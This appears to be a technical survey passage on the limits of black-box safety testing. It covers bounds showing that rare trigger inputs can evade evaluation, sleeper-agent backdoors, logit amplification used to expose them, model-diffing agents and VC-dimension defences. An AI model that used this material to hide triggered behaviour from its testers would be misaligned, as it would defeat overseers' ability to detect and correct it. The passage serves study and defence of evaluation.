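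In this example, the reference also shows partial progress. If only the black box did, its first report of a correct letter would reveal a difference, and even a preset tester could find it with 26 strings, one for each possible first letter. Adaptivity therefore matters most when the two systems behave alike along the path to the difference. For example, if both systems continue a conversation only after the right message at each of ten turns, and differ only at the end, an adaptive tester needs at most 100 × 10 = 1,000 sessions to reach the difference.

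*Choosing the Right Algorithm With Hints From Complexity Theory* (2021) reports that finding a single target string of n bits takes 2ⁿ⁻¹ + 0.5 queries on average, or about 524,000 for 20 bits, when each reply shows only whether the guess is correct. If each reply instead gives the number of correct bits, the number of queries needed falls to order n/log n. Even changing one bit at a time then takes at most 21 queries for 20 bits. Doerr notes that for most search problems, adaptive and preset methods differ by large factors.

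### Srivastava's bounds for safety evaluation

Srivastava (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, a preprint from February, applies this reasoning to safety tests. The tester wants to estimate a system's deployment risk, meaning its average loss in real use on a scale from 0 to 1. The argument for a tester who samples inputs at random has five premises:

- The system behaves differently on some set of trigger inputs.
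- A test input is a trigger with probability at most ε.
- An input in real use is a trigger with probability at least δ, which is larger than ε.
- On all other inputs, the system's outputs have exactly the same distribution as a safe system's. On trigger inputs, the two systems never give the same output.
- The tester sees only outputs, and has no sample of the inputs that occur in real use.

In one of Srivastava's examples, someone in a snowy region buys a self-driving car that its makers seldom test in snow. To put numbers on it, suppose snow falls on one test trip in 1,000 and on half of the owner's trips. A safe car never fails, while an unsafe one fails only on snowy trips and on all of them, so their deployment risks are 0 and 0.5.

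The proof compares only these two possibilities. There is a 90% chance that none of the 100 test trips has snow, in which case both cars have identical records. The tester must then give the same estimate for both, and whatever it is, the errors for the two cars add up to at least 0.5. If the car is equally likely to be safe or unsafe, the expected error is therefore at least 0.90 × 0.25, or about 0.23.

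Srivastava's general bound for random sampling with m test inputs is

expected error ≥ (δL/4)(1 − ε)ᵐ,

where L is the difference in average loss between trigger inputs and other inputs. For the car, this gives 0.11. The bound is correct but half as large as it could be, because the proof counts an error only when the estimate falls on the wrong side of the midpoint between the two risks. Adding up the errors directly, as in the example, replaces the 4 with a 2. When mε is at most 1/6, Srivastava's version is at least 5δL/24.

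For adaptive testers, Srivastava places the triggers at random, so that each input is a trigger with probability ε whatever the replies to earlier inputs were. No way of choosing probes then beats any other, and the chance of hitting a trigger in m queries is at most mε. The resulting bound is

expected error ≥ (εL/4)(1 − mε).

This bound has ε where the first has δ. With ε = 0.001, L = 1 and 100 queries, it guarantees an error of only 0.0002. Randomly placed triggers are on average as rare in real use as in testing, so the theorem does not show that an adaptive tester can overlook a large risk. Srivastava acknowledges this and says a larger gap requires a deployment environment with special information about the trigger.

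It is simpler to let the inputs in real use depend on the trigger. For example, some users might all write in a style that the tester has no reason to try. Comparing two possibilities then gives an expected error of at least (δL/2)(1 − mε), even if the tester is adaptive. For the figures in the car example, this bound is 0.225.

The adaptive theorem also needs an unstated assumption that the tester's probes make up only a small part of real use. If every user sent the same single input, a tester who tried that input would know the risk exactly. An extension to triggers that change the output only slightly also contains a mistake. Its adaptive bound includes a factor of 1 − c, where c measures how much the output changes. This factor is zero at c = 1, where the text says the bound matches the main theorem.

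Unlike estimating deployment risk, testing identity doesn't require the tester to know how people will use the system, but the limit on detection in Srivastava's argument still applies. As with the telltale events described earlier, the tester's distinguishing advantage is at most the chance of hitting a trigger. When the triggers are placed at random, that chance is at most mε for m probes, so with ε = 0.001 and 100 probes, the advantage is at most 0.1.

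Cryptographic results show that some differences are computationally infeasible to find by querying, as Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024) note in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*.

### Differences in real substitutes

These are worst-case bounds, and Srivastava says they don't imply that ordinary trained models have hidden triggers. A relay operator who swaps models to save money has little reason to make the substitute imitate the reference on ordinary prompts, and the audits described earlier caught nearly every swap to an unrelated model. If one ordinary prompt in ten reveals a swap, 29 random prompts give a 95% chance of detecting it.

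Even small changes to a model tend to affect its outputs on many inputs. *Diff Mining* compares a fine-tuned model's logits, the scores from which it calculates next-token probabilities, with those of the original model. Some tokens become consistently more or less likely after fine-tuning, even in text unrelated to the training data.

A tester who can read both models' logits can amplify these differences. Goodfire's *Discovering Undesired Rare Behaviors via Model Diff Amplification* multiplies the change in each logit by α, adds the result to the changed model's logit, and generates text from the new logits. With α = 1, a token that is ten times as likely in the changed model as in the original becomes roughly a hundred times as likely as in the original.

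Goodfire, an AI research company, tried this on small models. One was a version of Llama 3.2 1B whose fine-tuning data was 5% bad medical advice. When asked an unrelated question about a marriage, the model gave a harmful answer in about one reply in 10,000, and amplification raised the rate to one in 30. For a 95% chance of seeing at least one harmful answer, a tester would need about 30,000 ordinary replies but only 89 amplified ones.

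Another was a "sleeper agent", a model trained to repeat a hostile phrase whenever a certain marker appeared in the prompt. The phrase also appeared in about one in 5,000 replies when the marker was absent. Amplification raised this to one in 50, so the tester could discover the hidden behaviour without knowing its trigger.

Goodfire cautions that amplification overstates how often a behaviour occurs, so the tester has to measure the frequency separately. A perfect sleeper agent would never produce the phrase without its trigger, and Goodfire says future work needs better models of this kind. The experiment therefore shows that existing hidden behaviours can leak, but a careful designer might still be able to prevent this. Relay customers also rarely have the full logits that the method requires.

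When only text is available, another language model can search for differences. Anthropic's *A “diff” tool for AI* (2026) argues that benchmarks written by people can test only for risks somebody has already thought of. Methods that look for any difference in behaviour between two models are meant to fill this gap. Some use sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal activity into features people can interpret. *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (2026) found that a method based on a language model performed about as well as one that used a sparse autoencoder, and typically found more abstract differences.

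*Building and evaluating model diffing agents* describes an agent that proposes differences between two models and checks them. Checking matters because an agent that examines thousands of replies will find some patterns that arose by chance. A tester who wants a stated false-alarm rate should test each proposed difference on fresh replies.

These search methods make a tester more likely to find a typical difference, but they don't put an upper limit on the chance of missing a rare one. This matters more when a customer is worried about deliberate sabotage, which may not show up on ordinary prompts. Ordinary prompts are enough if the concern is that the provider substituted a cheaper model.

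### Knowledge that restores a guarantee

A limit on the system's complexity can restore a guarantee, as the limit on the number of states did for finite machines. *Under manipulations, are some AI models harder to audit?* (Godinot, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2024) examines the case without such a limit. An auditor tests whether a platform approves people from two groups at different rates. After the audit, the platform may change its model as long as it keeps every answer it has already given.

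If the model could be any function at all, its answers about some people carry no information about anyone else. Godinot and colleagues prove that the difference in approval rates can then still change by as much as

2 − (share of group 1 audited + share of group 2 audited).

After an auditor checks 30% of each group, the platform can still change its results by up to 1.4 out of a maximum of 2, whichever people the auditor picks. An adaptive strategy can do better than random sampling only if the auditor knows which kind of model the platform uses, and even then not always. In experiments on three datasets, platforms with more flexible models could change their results more after an audit.

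Christiano and colleagues measure the complexity of a class of yes-or-no functions by its VC dimension, the size of the largest set of inputs on which the class can produce every possible pattern of answers. An attacker modifies a function so that it gives the wrong answer on a randomly chosen trigger, and on at most a fraction ε of inputs overall. The defender receives a function and one input, and has to decide whether that input is a trigger.

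They prove that a defender with unlimited computing power can succeed with high confidence exactly when ε is much smaller than 1 divided by the VC dimension. The defender uses the function's answers on random inputs to predict the correct answer to the suspicious input, then compares this prediction with the actual answer. It repeats this with new samples and takes a majority vote.

For example, let the VC dimension be 10 and ε be one in a million. With 2,999 random examples, the best prediction methods are wrong at most 10/3,000 (0.33%) of the time. The chance that the examples include any altered answer is at most 0.3%, so a single prediction fails less than 0.7% of the time. A rarer trigger is easier to detect in this setting because it is less likely to contaminate the examples.

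This result lets a user check each input as it arrives, without searching for the trigger, but it doesn't let a tester certify a system in advance. It assumes that the attacker can't choose the trigger and, in Christiano and colleagues' setting, that the defender has a full description of the function. Large neural networks can have very high VC dimensions, and in those cases the result covers only extremely rare triggers.

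A tester who knows the distribution of inputs in real use can obtain a different guarantee. If the tester draws probes from that distribution, a trigger is as common in testing as in use, so when no probe reveals a difference, the rule of three bounds how often users will encounter one. If the test distribution only approximates real use, the guarantee is weaker. For example, if no group of inputs is more than ten times as common in use as in testing, and 3,000 test draws reveal no difference, then with 95% confidence the rate of differences is below 0.1% in testing and below 1% in use.

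*BEAVER* (2025) gives guarantees of this kind for a stated distribution of prompts. Using 300 prompts designed to extract private information, it certified with 95% confidence that at least 42% of such prompts were risky for each of five models.

Other researchers use small samples to predict rare behaviour in much larger ones. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) took 7,725 prompts (25 paraphrases of each of 309 queries) and randomly assigned 30% to an evaluation set. Estimates from that set reliably predicted how likely the other 70% were to include a prompt above a given level of risk. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) makes forecasts for deployments up to 1,000 times larger than the evaluation. It doesn't study what happens if users start sending different kinds of queries, as in Srivastava's car example.

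A tester with access to the black box's internals may be able to confirm that it runs the same weights, software and settings as the reference, in which case no search for triggers is necessary. If the weights differ, the behaviour may still be the same, but the tester can investigate the difference. *Watch the Weights* (2025) argues for examining the weights themselves, because methods that study a model's internal activity on a fixed dataset can detect only behaviour that the dataset triggers. *Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* isolates implanted behaviour by finding the main direction in which fine-tuning changed the weights.

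These methods find evidence of a difference but don't by themselves limit the chance of missing one. To limit that chance, the tester must know how accurate the inspection is. Srivastava analyses an internal detector whose quality γ is its rate of correctly flagging triggers plus its rate of correctly passing other inputs, minus 1. With γ = 0.8, Srivastava's theorem requires 15,415 inputs from real use, and as many from testing, to estimate deployment risk to within 0.1 with 95% confidence. But a tester who has inputs from real use and can score the replies can get the same accuracy without the detector, by averaging the loss on 185 such inputs and applying Hoeffding's inequality.
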